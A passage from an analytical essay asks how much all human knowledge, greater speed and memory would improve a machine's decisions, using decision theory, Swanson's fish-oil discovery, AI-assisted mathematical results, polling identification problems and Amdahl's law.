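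Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected that such examples compare two different games. He showed that when both are parts of one larger game, a player who alone receives better information can't be worse off in equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy alone. The insurance case is consistent with this, because a patient who took the test in secret could buy the cover if he was ill and save the premium if he was healthy. The harm comes from what the insurer knows about him. A superintelligence would have trouble keeping its abilities secret, so people would assume that it knew more than they did, and some might refuse to bargain or bet with it.

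Better reasoning on both sides can also cause harm. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If they play a fixed number of rounds, perfect reasoners will betray each other from the start. They foresee betrayal in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Players with limited memory can sustain cooperation in the same game, according to a theorem cited by Russell and Subramanian. They credit it to Neyman in 1985, and Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved it in 1994.

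The people who judge an agent's decisions may also value outcomes differently from the agent. Suppose ill patients take longer than a month to recover, and a health ministry gives a clinic one point for each treated patient who is well a month later and deducts one for each who isn't. Without a test, the clinic scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per patient by treating everyone, and the patients get their average of 0.2. With a perfect test, the clinic treats only the healthy, which raises its score to 0.7 but lowers the patients' average to −2.8. The theorem holds for the clinic's score but not for the patients' average.

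### Computation does not choose the decision rule

A decision-maker with a correct model and unlimited computing power still needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Dominitz and Manski discuss three well-known rules, which can disagree even in a very small problem. Suppose there are three options, whose payoffs depend on which of two states is the true one:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Expected value at even odds | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
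|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −1 | 4.5 | −1 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Maximising expected value at even odds leads to A. The maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied, is to choose the option with the best worst case, which is B. Another statistician, Leonard Savage, thought this too pessimistic and suggested looking at regret, which is how far an option's payoff in a state falls short of the highest payoff in that state. For example, B's regret in state 1 is 10 − 3 = 7. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is C.

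None of the three options dominates another, so rejecting dominated options doesn't narrow the choice. A faster computer would fill in the table sooner but couldn't add anything to it. Information about the odds might help someone who maximises expected value, since A is best only if state 1 has a probability above 40%. Where there is no credible basis for the odds, somebody has to choose a decision rule. Dominitz and Manski note that decision theory does not rank any of these rules as more intelligent than the others.

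Even the value of free information depends on the decision rule. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Nobody who maximises expected utility can have both preferences, but some decision theorists think it is reasonable to have both.

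Ahmed and Salow show that such a person may have reason to refuse free information. Suppose a random number from 1 to 100 settles the gambles in both problems, and she can find out beforehand whether it is above 11. If it is, her choice makes no difference in either problem. If it isn't, both problems become the same choice, between a sure $1 million and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Whichever she would then choose goes against her original preference in one of the two problems, so in that problem she would rather not find out.

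### Does "smarter" need a single scale?

If reasonable rules can rank three options differently, there may also be no single correct way to rank minds. In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed scoring the intelligence of any agent, human or machine, by its average performance across all possible environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Different weights could change which of two agents scores higher, and Dominitz and Manski object that nobody has given a good reason to think simpler environments more likely.

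In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at other things. Kelly adds that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind built to do everything will do each thing less well than a specialised one. He points out that after two centuries of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task.

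A system that was ahead of people on every dimension could be ranked above them without a single scale. This is dominance applied to abilities instead of payoffs, just as an athlete who wins all ten events of a decathlon is the best decathlete under any sensible scoring system. To rule out such a system, Kelly has to rely on his prediction that "no one entity will do all we do better", and trade-offs give that prediction only weak support. They imply that a generalist will lose to specialists, but the comparison in premise 3 is with people, who are generalists too. A large enough machine could also contain many specialised programs and pick the right one for each task.

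Kelly doubts that silicon could ever run human-like thought at a useful speed. If he is right, the monotonicity argument does not apply to people, because the machine couldn't fall back on copying what they do. It might still outperform them by other methods, and Kelly notes that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. If the machine was ahead on most dimensions and behind on a few, neither would dominate. Which judged better would then depend on how much those few mattered to the decision, just as the better medical test depended on how bad the side effects were.

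## What possessing all human knowledge would add

A machine that had read everything would hold facts that no single person has ever put together. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist who was not a doctor, showed that some of these combinations could be medically useful. He linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers close up. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about software for finding such links, sets out the inference. It connects a treatment, A, to a disease, C, through something they have in common, B:

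1. B and C: a few reports had found that patients with Raynaud's have unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells.
2. A and B: other reports, which did not mention Raynaud's in their titles, had found that fish oil in the diet makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible.
3. A and C: fish oil might therefore help patients with Raynaud's.

Anyone could have read both sets of reports, but the researchers in one field did not know about the other. Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge", according to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*. He found a similar link between magnesium and migraine.

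The third step is a guess, not a deduction. Paracetamol lowers a fever, and malaria causes fever, but paracetamol doesn't cure malaria because the fever is only a symptom. Thick blood might likewise not have been a cause of Raynaud's, so somebody had to try fish oil on patients. In a trial published three years later, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil, and researchers tested their fingers in cold water. Among patients with the primary form, which isn't caused by another disease, the cold no longer brought on an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. The trial was small, but it supported Swanson's guess for the primary form.

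A machine with all human knowledge would have both halves of every such link, along with a vast number of pairs that lead to no discovery. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked everything indirectly connected to Raynaud's by the number of intermediate terms, and fish oil came 1,025th. A laboratory running ten trials a year in that order would take about a century to reach it. Magnesium came 166th on the list for migraine. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* used a program trained on examples to recognise which intermediate terms tend to be useful, and fish oil came between 45th and 121st, depending on the other settings.

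Besides storing facts, the machine would have to bring the right ones together and recognise that the combination was worth testing. A million separate facts make about 500 billion pairs. Looking at every pair, at one a second, would take nearly 16,000 years, and many discoveries need more than two facts.

### Why did language models make so few connections?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a puzzle about language models, the AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text. He said they had memorised almost everything people have written, yet had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He thought even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised so much would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and see a possible cure.

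Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* printed Dwarkesh Patel's question in February 2025. The blogger who posted it recalled answering in 2023, "I think they have, we just haven't asked them". By 2025 the blogger was less sure of that answer, and Patel reported that nobody had given him a good one.

One possible answer is that language models do nothing between questions and don't learn from experience, whereas people often have ideas when their minds wander. *LLM Daydreaming*, an essay written while the puzzle still stood, makes this argument and proposes a background process that keeps picking pairs of ideas from the model's memory and looking for links between them. Most pairs would be useless, as with the candidates for Raynaud's, so the process would use a lot of computing power for each good idea.

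Patel's question was fair at the time, but in 2026 AI systems made discoveries that people had failed to make for decades, most clearly in mathematics.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with a spacing of 1, a typical point has four others at distance 1. It has 12 at distance 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns the distances of 5 into distances of 1, so a typical point has 12 others one unit away instead of four.

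Erdős chose the distance so that the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. The number is about n^(1 + c/log log n), where c is a constant, so the exponent approaches 1 as n increases. He conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had found arrangements that do. Will Sawin, a mathematician who studied the proof, put the gain at roughly 1% more pairs for each doubling of the number of points, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*.

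The model's route is unusually well documented, because nine mathematicians checked the proof and explained how it works, and some of them discuss the model's reasoning. Alon, Bloom and colleagues explain in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that each point of Erdős's grid can be written as a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Mathematicians know many similar but richer number systems. The natural way to generalise the grid is to choose one of these systems and take larger and larger pieces of it. Sawin showed that this only gives Erdős's figure again, so anyone who tried it would have no reason to think that richer systems help. The model instead kept the size of the piece fixed and moved through an infinite sequence of richer and richer systems. A 1964 theorem by Golod and Shafarevich guarantees that a suitable sequence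 exists.

Most of what the proof needed was therefore already in print, but in number theory, while the problem was in geometry. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, thinks a human solver would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and know the relevant number theory well. Few people, if any, met all four conditions.

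Arul Shankar, who commented on the model's reasoning, noted that it also searched quickly through a vast array of ideas from many parts of mathematics, mostly to build a counterexample. Once it reached the crucial idea, it worked methodically towards the proof.

The nine mathematicians differ on how original that idea was. Shankar thinks the result shows that AI models can have original and ingenious ideas. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample himself and had thought of using richer and richer systems, but he was daunted because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's proof, but she adds that nobody had a reason to bring such a group together.

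The gain seems to have come mainly from combining known results, though it also took a long search for the right ones and one step that was at least unusual. This is good evidence that knowledge scattered among specialists can solve a famous problem when one system has all of it, but weaker evidence about how often this will happen. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, observes that the best mathematics AI has produced on its own has come from working through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. Wood warns that the visible successes leave out all the times an AI system claimed to have a proof and was wrong.

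### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture had been open since 1939. It concerns maps that move points in space using formulas built only from addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never merges points that are very close together. According to the conjecture, such a map can't merge distant points either, and formulas of the same kind can always undo it.

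In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge found a counterexample in three dimensions using Claude Fable, a model made by Anthropic. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, wrote it out on his blog in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With u = 1 + xy, the map sends the point (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
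- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. For example, the last formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 for the second point. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

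The map is easy to check, but random guessing would almost certainly not have found it. Tao explains that for the determinant to be constant, about 1,300 non-constant terms have to cancel out, and each of the three formulas has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

Mathematicians have since explained why the map works. The product (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) splits into one bracket and a pair in three ways, because any of the three brackets can be the one on its own. Multiplication therefore sends three different splits to the same product. But if the product changes very slightly, its roots (1, 2 and 3) also move very slightly, so someone who knew which bracket was on its own can still identify it after the change. Multiplication can therefore send distant splits to the same product but not neighbouring ones, which is the behaviour the conjecture ruled out. The last step is to describe a suitable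 collection of splits with three ordinary coordinates. Tao showed that this works but admitted that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

This explanation came after the discovery, so Fable may have found the map another way. In a forum post soon after the discovery, *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, SonOfLilit noted that nobody had published the model's reasoning. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) derives one by making the simplest available choice at each stage, but its author had already seen Alpöge's example. Since the algebra is old and blind search would have failed, a well-guided search seems the most likely route, though Fable may also have had a new idea that nobody has seen. Akhil Mathew, who suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Fortune (2026) that current AI gives mathematicians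 the "how" without the "why".

A machine with all human knowledge would know whether a result it reached was new, while a system that has learned from a huge amount of text may not. Anthropic reports that when Claude reached a finding during a different project in number theory, it downloaded 54 papers to check that the finding was new.

Both results answer Patel's question for mathematics, where a reader can check a new connection by reasoning alone. They answer it less completely for medicine, his example, because nobody could have confirmed Swanson's connection without giving fish oil to patients.

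### Knowledge that is not in any library

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that "we can know more than we can tell", and the knowledge we can't tell is now called tacit knowledge. Most cyclists can't explain how they stay upright. Polanyi gave the rule in his 1958 book *Personal Knowledge*: for a given lean, the rider steers along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it wouldn't stop a beginner from falling off. A machine that had read every book about cycling would be in much the same position as the beginner.

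Some tacit knowledge can be put into words with effort. The nurses who sensed infections in newborn babies, for example, eventually listed the signs. A machine can also learn some skills from examples instead of descriptions. One of Polanyi's examples was recognising a face, which people do easily without being able to say how. Computers have now learned to do it from large numbers of photographs. Tacit knowledge therefore limits what a machine can learn by reading more than what it can learn overall. The machine would still need suitable examples, and there may be no recording of how hard a surgeon presses on a particular kind of tissue.

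Experts' unwritten knowledge can also mislead them. Tsimerman's sense that sequences of richer and richer number systems usually end badly was probably right in general, but it counted against the one approach that worked. A machine that absorbed all of an expert's instincts would absorb that one too.

The economist Friedrich Hayek described a different kind of missing knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that a central planner could not run an economy by collecting all the relevant facts in one place, because many of those facts are local and soon out of date, such as which ship is about to sail half-empty or which machine is idle this week. The people on the spot know these things but often have no reason to write them down.

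Hayek thought that prices let people act on such facts without knowing them. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a valuable new use for tin, the price goes up. Manufacturers all over the world then use less tin, though hardly any of them know what happened. A machine could watch the price too, but people can already do that.

Some facts don't exist anywhere until somebody acts. A baker who wonders whether customers would pay £4 for a loaf can ask them, but people don't always do what they say they would. The surest way to find out is to charge £4 for a week. Simon's house-seller likewise learned what buyers would pay only as their offers came in.

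A modern machine could collect far more local facts than any planner in 1945, because phones, tills and sensors record so much in real time. It could also test prices itself. This weakens Hayek's point considerably where such records exist, but a machine that constantly gathers new facts has more than the human knowledge the thought experiment gives it. It also needs people to share what they know, and they may refuse if they expect the machine to use the information against them.

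### Questions that existing data cannot settle

Even if the machine could overcome both problems and had every fact anyone has ever observed, some practical questions would still have no answer. Econometricians call this an identification problem, an uncertainty that no amount of additional data of the same kind can remove. Dominitz and Manski illustrate it with an American election poll from May 2024. About 1.4% of the sample responded, and 54.4% of respondents favoured Donald Trump.

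What share of the whole population favoured him? Let q be the unknown share among the 98.6% who didn't respond. Then:

total support = 0.014 × 0.544 + 0.986 × q.

The first term is about 0.008. Total support is therefore 0.8% if none of the people who didn't respond favoured him (q = 0) and 99.4% if all of them did (q = 1). The poll can't narrow that range without some assumption about the people who didn't respond.

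A larger poll wouldn't solve the problem of nonresponse. If pollsters approach 100,000 people, about 1,400 respond, and the usual margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points. If they approach ten million, the margin falls to about 0.3 points, but it covers only people willing to respond. Without assumptions about the other 98.6%, the true figure could still be anywhere from 0.8% to 99.4%.

Pollsters get a single figure by assuming that people who don't respond have the same preferences, on average, as similar people who do. Dominitz and Manski don't find this credible and recommend weaker assumptions. For example, if support among nonrespondents is within five points of support among respondents, then q is between 49.4% and 59.4%, and total support is between 49.5% and 59.3%. This range is far more useful, though it doesn't quite establish that Trump had a majority. Stronger assumptions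 give more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

A machine with all human knowledge could compare people by age, income, job, neighbourhood and much else, but this wouldn't necessarily account for differences between people who respond to a survey and people who don't. The statistician Donald Rubin argued in 1977 that the more background information researchers have, the more confident they can be that it accounts for these differences. Manski replied that there is no general reason to expect this. Suppose that people who distrust institutions tend to ignore pollsters and also tend to vote differently from their neighbours. Matching people by age and income won't correct for distrust, and neither will adding 50 more variables if none of them reflects it.

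The same difficulty affects any choice between treatments, because nobody can observe how a patient who took one treatment would have done on another. Suppose half the people with an illness choose to take a drug, and 70% of them recover, compared with 50% of those who don't take it. If everyone had taken it, the recovery rate would have been between 35% and 85%, because nobody knows how the other half would have responded. If nobody had taken it, the rate would have been between 25% and 75%. The drug could therefore raise the recovery rate by as much as 60 percentage points or lower it by as much as 40. Perfect records of a billion such patients would not narrow this range.

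A machine could avoid many of these problems by collecting a different kind of data. Dominitz and Manski suggest that pollsters follow up people who didn't respond and compare past polls with election results. For the drug, the machine could arrange a trial in which a coin toss decides who takes it. The two groups would then be alike on average, so their recovery rates would be a good guide to how everyone would do with and without the drug. Real trials are messier because some patients don't take their pills and others drop out. Trials also require patients, permission and time, which knowledge alone doesn't provide.

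The machine might also choose better assumptions. It could compare thousands of past polls with the election results, estimate how far people who responded had differed from those who didn't, and judge whether the latest election resembled the earlier ones. Human experts do this too, but with less evidence and less time. Dominitz and Manski doubt that AI built on current machine learning will do it better. They base this mainly on published research rather than on tests of how well AI systems choose assumptions. In that research, programs usually fill gaps with values estimated from the available data. They don't rule out that AI will find a better approach that people can't yet imagine.

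Premise 3 also requires only that the machine do better than people, who face the same gaps in the data. A machine that reported a range of 49.5% to 59.3%, and gave its reasons for the five-point limit, would improve on a pollster who reported 54.4%. It would have a smaller advantage over experts who already work with ranges, as Dominitz and Manski recommend.

Experiments are not always possible. Climate researchers, for example, have only one climate history to learn from, and several models that make different forecasts fit it reasonably well. Dominitz and Manski conjecture that systems that only learn patterns from large amounts of data won't be able to tell which model is right. They expect any solution to depend on knowledge of how the climate works, and a machine with all human knowledge would at least have as much of that knowledge as anyone.

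## What greater speed and memory would add

A machine with all human knowledge would still have limited time to apply it to each decision. The doctor in the thought experiment has fifteen minutes per patient. A mind a thousand times faster could do 250 hours of thinking in that time, or about six working weeks. It could review a lot of medical literature, but it would learn nothing more about this patient unless somebody examined him or ran another test.

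### From fast hardware to fast thinking

People usually argue that machine minds could be very fast by comparing the parts of brains and computers. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, as Bostrom noted in *Superintelligence*, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Signals travel along nerve fibres at no more than about 120 metres a second, while computer parts can exchange signals at close to the speed of light, about 2.5 million times as fast.

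These ratios don't measure how fast a machine would think, because a thought takes far more than one firing or one cycle. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, and huge numbers of them work at once, so a computer may need a great many operations to match what they do in an instant. A large language model may perform hundreds of billions of multiplications to produce each token (a word or part of a word), and it usually has to finish one token before starting the next.

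Timing the models at work is more informative. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a speed of 103 tokens a second for Anthropic's model at its highest effort setting, soon after its release in November 2026. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so this is about 4,600 words a minute, nearly 40 times as fast as a very good typist.

Even so, the model took an average of 44 minutes per task in a set of difficult tests, enough time to write 200,000 words at 103 tokens a second. Models of this kind write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which offsets much of their speed.

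Fable 5.2 ranked first of 74 models for the quality of its results but 72nd of 73 for the time it took. Mercury 2, one of the fastest models, produced 939 tokens a second in July 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, but it was not among the four highest-scoring models. Customers can also pay for speed alone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a mode that generates text up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price.

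### Speeding up the mind or the world

Extra speed improves decisions only if the rest of the world doesn't speed up too. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) considers what happens when a mind, its surroundings or both run faster.

If a decision-maker and the events it must respond to speed up equally, its decisions get no better. In a computer simulation of a hospital that runs a thousand times faster than a real one, the simulated doctor thinks a thousand times faster, but her patients also get worse a thousand times faster, so she has no more time to think about each patient than a real doctor does. People outside would see the hospital finish a century's work in about five weeks, but the treatment would be no better than in a real hospital.

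If a mind speeds up but the world around it does not, it can think more about each thing it observes, and Hutter expected this to lead to better decisions. But it also gets less information for each hour of its own thinking. If a patient takes ten seconds to answer a question, a mind running a thousand times faster has the equivalent of nearly three hours to think before the answer is complete. Hutter suspected that there is a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information, though he thought this was much less clear than the limit on how much information a slow mind can process.

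Speeding up only a person's surroundings leaves them less time to think. Someone whose slow colleagues start replying at once can make better-informed decisions, but has less time between replies.

Greater speed would usually let the machine in the thought experiment think more before acting, because illnesses, harvests and court cases would carry on at their old pace. The advantage would be smaller where competitors also had fast machines. If every trading firm doubles the speed of its software, none of them can do more thinking before its competitors act.

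### Diminishing returns to thinking time

In chess, looking slightly further ahead can take far more computation. Simon estimated that there are 10²⁴ possible continuations over eight moves by each player. This implies about 32 legal moves at each turn, because 32¹⁶ is roughly 10²⁴. A program that examined every line would therefore need to be about 32 × 32, or 1,000, times faster to look ahead one more move by each player in the same time. Real chess programs skip most lines, so they gain more from extra speed than this calculation suggests, but the number of lines still multiplies with every move.

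A common rule of thumb among people who test chess programs is that doubling a program's thinking time adds about 50 points to its rating, and less when it already has plenty of time. A player with a 50-point lead can expect to score about 57% against an opponent, counting a draw as half a win. Making a program a thousand times faster amounts to about ten doublings. If each added the full 50 points, the faster program would score about 95% against the original, but the tenth doubling would take 512 times as much extra computation as the first and add no more points.

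In some tasks, more thinking eventually stops helping. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and then there is nothing left to improve. Hutter points out that many AI methods for realistic learning problems also stop improving before they reach the best possible performance, however much computation they get. Too little data may also limit performance. The baker who has only five days of sales records can't work out his shops' true averages, even if he studies the records for a year.

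Current models haven't reached this point on hard tasks. According to LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026), the model is worth using only at high effort, where it performs very well but costs a lot. It is less effective at medium and low effort. At the highest setting, it generated 275 million tokens in Artificial Analysis's tests and scored 65, compared with medians of about 73 million tokens and 40 for similar models. Since these are different models, we can't tell from their scores how much of the gap came from thinking longer. The average task cost $26.54, so a user would want a good reason to double the effort again.

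### The limit set by waiting

Most projects include some waiting. Suppose one takes 80 days of thinking and 20 days of waiting for laboratory results. If thinking becomes a thousand times faster, the 80 days shrink to about two hours, but the 20 days remain. The project goes from 100 days to just over 20, so it is only about five times faster.

In general, if a share p of the original time is thinking, and thinking becomes s times faster, the new time is (1 − p) + p/s of the old one. The whole project therefore speeds up by a factor of:

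1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to show the limits of computers with many processors. However large s becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p).

| Share of thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

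In the middle row, thinking ten times faster already brings most of the possible gain. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than people would get the full benefit of its speed only in work that is almost entirely thinking.

Checking mathematical proofs is work of this kind. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, in enough detail for a computer to check every step. One famous target was Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995.

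A mathematician had a five-year grant to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it so that a computer can check it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete version that dozens of AI agents, copies of a model that each work through a task independently using software tools, had written in 11 days. If five years is a fair guess for people, the agents were more than 160 times faster. They were following a proof that mathematicians already had, which is why the grant holder said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

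Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a larger project, the formalisation of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its proof runs to about 15,000 pages, written by around 100 mathematicians. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, formalised the proof in 24 days. They found 34 noteworthy places where the published record needed correcting, along with many misprints and other small errors. Speed improved judgement here as well as saving time, because people would have taken too long to check every line by hand.

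Even pure thinking involves some waiting, because many steps can't start until others finish. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) reports that a team of 1,000 agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem again in 28.7 hours, about nine times faster than the first team. The second team also had a newer model and 47 results that the first team had already proved, so the extra agents can't explain all of the speedup.

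A Chinese project that formalised part of the classification gives a better idea of the limit. Its proof contains 30,298 statements, and the longest chain in which each depends on the one before is 458 levels deep, according to the newspaper article by 韩 (2026), *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*. If every statement took equally long to prove, an unlimited number of agents could work at most about 66 times as fast as one agent (30,298 / 458). Working in parallel actually made the project 4.2 times as fast. The system ran independent tasks side by side, but made any change that might affect the whole proof one at a time.

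Medicine involves much more waiting. Swanson suggested fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome in 1986, and the small trial that supported the idea appeared three years later. A new drug needs larger trials, and testing it in people usually takes several years. Faster thinking can't make patients' bodies respond sooner.

As thinking gets faster, waiting takes up a larger share of a project. Waiting for laboratory results took up a fifth of the original 100-day project, but it takes up more than 99% of the faster one. If AI helps scientists think of hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them, the bottleneck in research will move from thinking to testing.

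But Amdahl's law assumes that the plan stays the same. Better thinking can change the plan, so the law firmly limits how much faster a machine could carry out a given project, but is a much weaker limit on how much faster it could reach the same goal. A laboratory running ten trials a year would have needed about a century to reach fish oil using the simple ranking of candidates for Raynaud's syndrome, but between five and 12 years using the trained program's ranking, even though each trial would have taken just as long. A machine could also design more informative trials, or replace some experiments with simulations where the underlying science is good enough.

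### Holding a whole problem in mind

Writing things down makes up for much of the limitation of human working memory, but it doesn't bring the right facts together. Suppose a detective has 100 notes, and the solution depends on four that mean nothing separately. If she can think about only four notes at a time, she has 3,921,225 possible sets to check. At one second per set, that would take about 45 days without sleep. In practice, she would start with the most promising notes, but that helps only if she can tell which ones they are. A mind that could take in all 100 notes at once might notice the connection immediately.

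Writing down intermediate conclusions often helps people find contradictions. The statements "Anna is older than Ben", "Ben is older than Carl" and "Carl is older than Anna" can't all be true, but any two of them can, so someone who looked at two at a time and wrote nothing down would never find the contradiction. With paper, she can combine the first two into "Anna is older than Carl" and compare that with the third. With thousands of statements, there are far too many intermediate conclusions to write down, so she has to guess which ones will matter.

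Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem may be a real example. In 1993 a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap in his first version. He spent a year trying to repair it, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor, and had almost given up when he realised that an approach he had discarded would fix it. He presumably still knew about that approach, but hadn't seen how it could fill the gap. A mind that kept every discarded idea in view might have seen this sooner. But the year of work may have taught Wiles something he needed in order to recognise the answer.

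A language model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, is its closest equivalent to working memory. Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens, or about 1,500 pages, according to Artificial Analysis. In the standard design, the model can compare each token with every earlier one as it processes text. A person who can hold four chunks in working memory can't do anything like this, although one chunk may contain a lot of information, as a chess master's might be a whole arrangement of pieces.

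A model may not use a page well even when it is in the context window, and large projects don't fit in the window anyway. Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents quickly lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that kept better notes, in the form of a map of all the statements and which depended on which. The 1,000 agents in the later run didn't use this platform, but Martin explains that they claimed tasks and left notes for one another in a shared database. In the Chinese project, the longest single run lasted about nine days, and the system had to compress its information hundreds of times to keep going.

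The proof of the classification is far too long to fit in even a very large window. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, gives its length as 43.1 million lines, based on 715 papers and books. If each line took ten tokens, the proof would fill Fable's window more than 400 times. Today's machines can hold far more text at once than people can, but on the largest problems they too depend on notes and have some of the same trouble keeping track.

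A machine with a bigger memory would also need more speed, because ten times as many items make about a hundred times as many pairs to compare, and the number of groups of three or four grows even faster. Even with an enormous memory, the machine would have to be selective about which connections to look for.

### Could a person follow any thought the machine had?

Some people argue that greater speed and memory, being differences of quantity, can't give a machine any thought that a person couldn't have in principle. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing based his abstract model of a computer on a person following rules with pencil and paper. With unlimited paper, time and patience, such a person could carry out any computation that a machine could.

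On this view, the decisive leap came when our ancestors acquired language and abstract reasoning. People invented Turing's model and can teach it to each other, but not to a chimpanzee. There would be no second leap of this kind, so a superintelligence would resemble a very clever person with an excellent memory and a lot of time.

This argument is weak because a person could carry out a computation without understanding the thought it produces. If a language model needed a trillion operations for each token, a person doing one operation a second would take about 32,000 years to work out a single token by hand, and might still have no idea why the model produced it. Turing's result concerns what people can compute, and nobody has proved a similar theorem about what they can understand. Many adults never master algebra even with good teaching, so it is hard to believe that everyone has already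 crossed the last important threshold in understanding.

Hutter doubts that speed alone explains why people are more intelligent than dogs, even if we can't say exactly what does. He also sees no good reason to think that people are near the top of the scale of intelligence. If they were, they could record what a society of fast machines did, play it back in slow motion and understand it. He thinks this unlikely but can't rule it out. If the machines were a thousand times faster than people, slow motion would also be impractical, since one day of their activity would take nearly three years to watch.

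A large enough difference in quantity can also make new things possible. Consider a chain of 458 steps, like the longest one in the Chinese project. A reasoner who makes a mistake in one step out of 100 has about a 1% chance (0.99⁴⁵⁸) of finishing without a mistake. For a reasoner who makes a mistake in one step out of 10,000, the chance is about 96%. Both can do every individual step, but only the second can rely on the conclusion. The first could catch up by checking each step several times, but that would take longer.

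Formal proofs give some support to both sides. Each step in Lean follows from explicit rules, so a patient person could check any part of the classification. But someone who read ten lines a minute, eight hours a day, would need about 25 years to read it all, and might still not see why the theorem is true. Long arguments often get shorter, though. Martin's team produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem one-seventh the length of the first team's, and mathematicians found a fairly simple account of the Jacobian counterexample soon after Fable produced it.

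People may therefore understand many of a machine's discoveries once someone finds a good explanation, even discoveries they could never have made themselves. Nobody knows whether every discovery has an explanation short enough for a person to follow. Premise 3 doesn't depend on the answer, because decisions have deadlines. If the doctor needed 25 years to follow the machine's reasoning, she couldn't use it to reach the same decision herself in fifteen minutes.

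## What stays unpredictable or uncomputable for any intelligence

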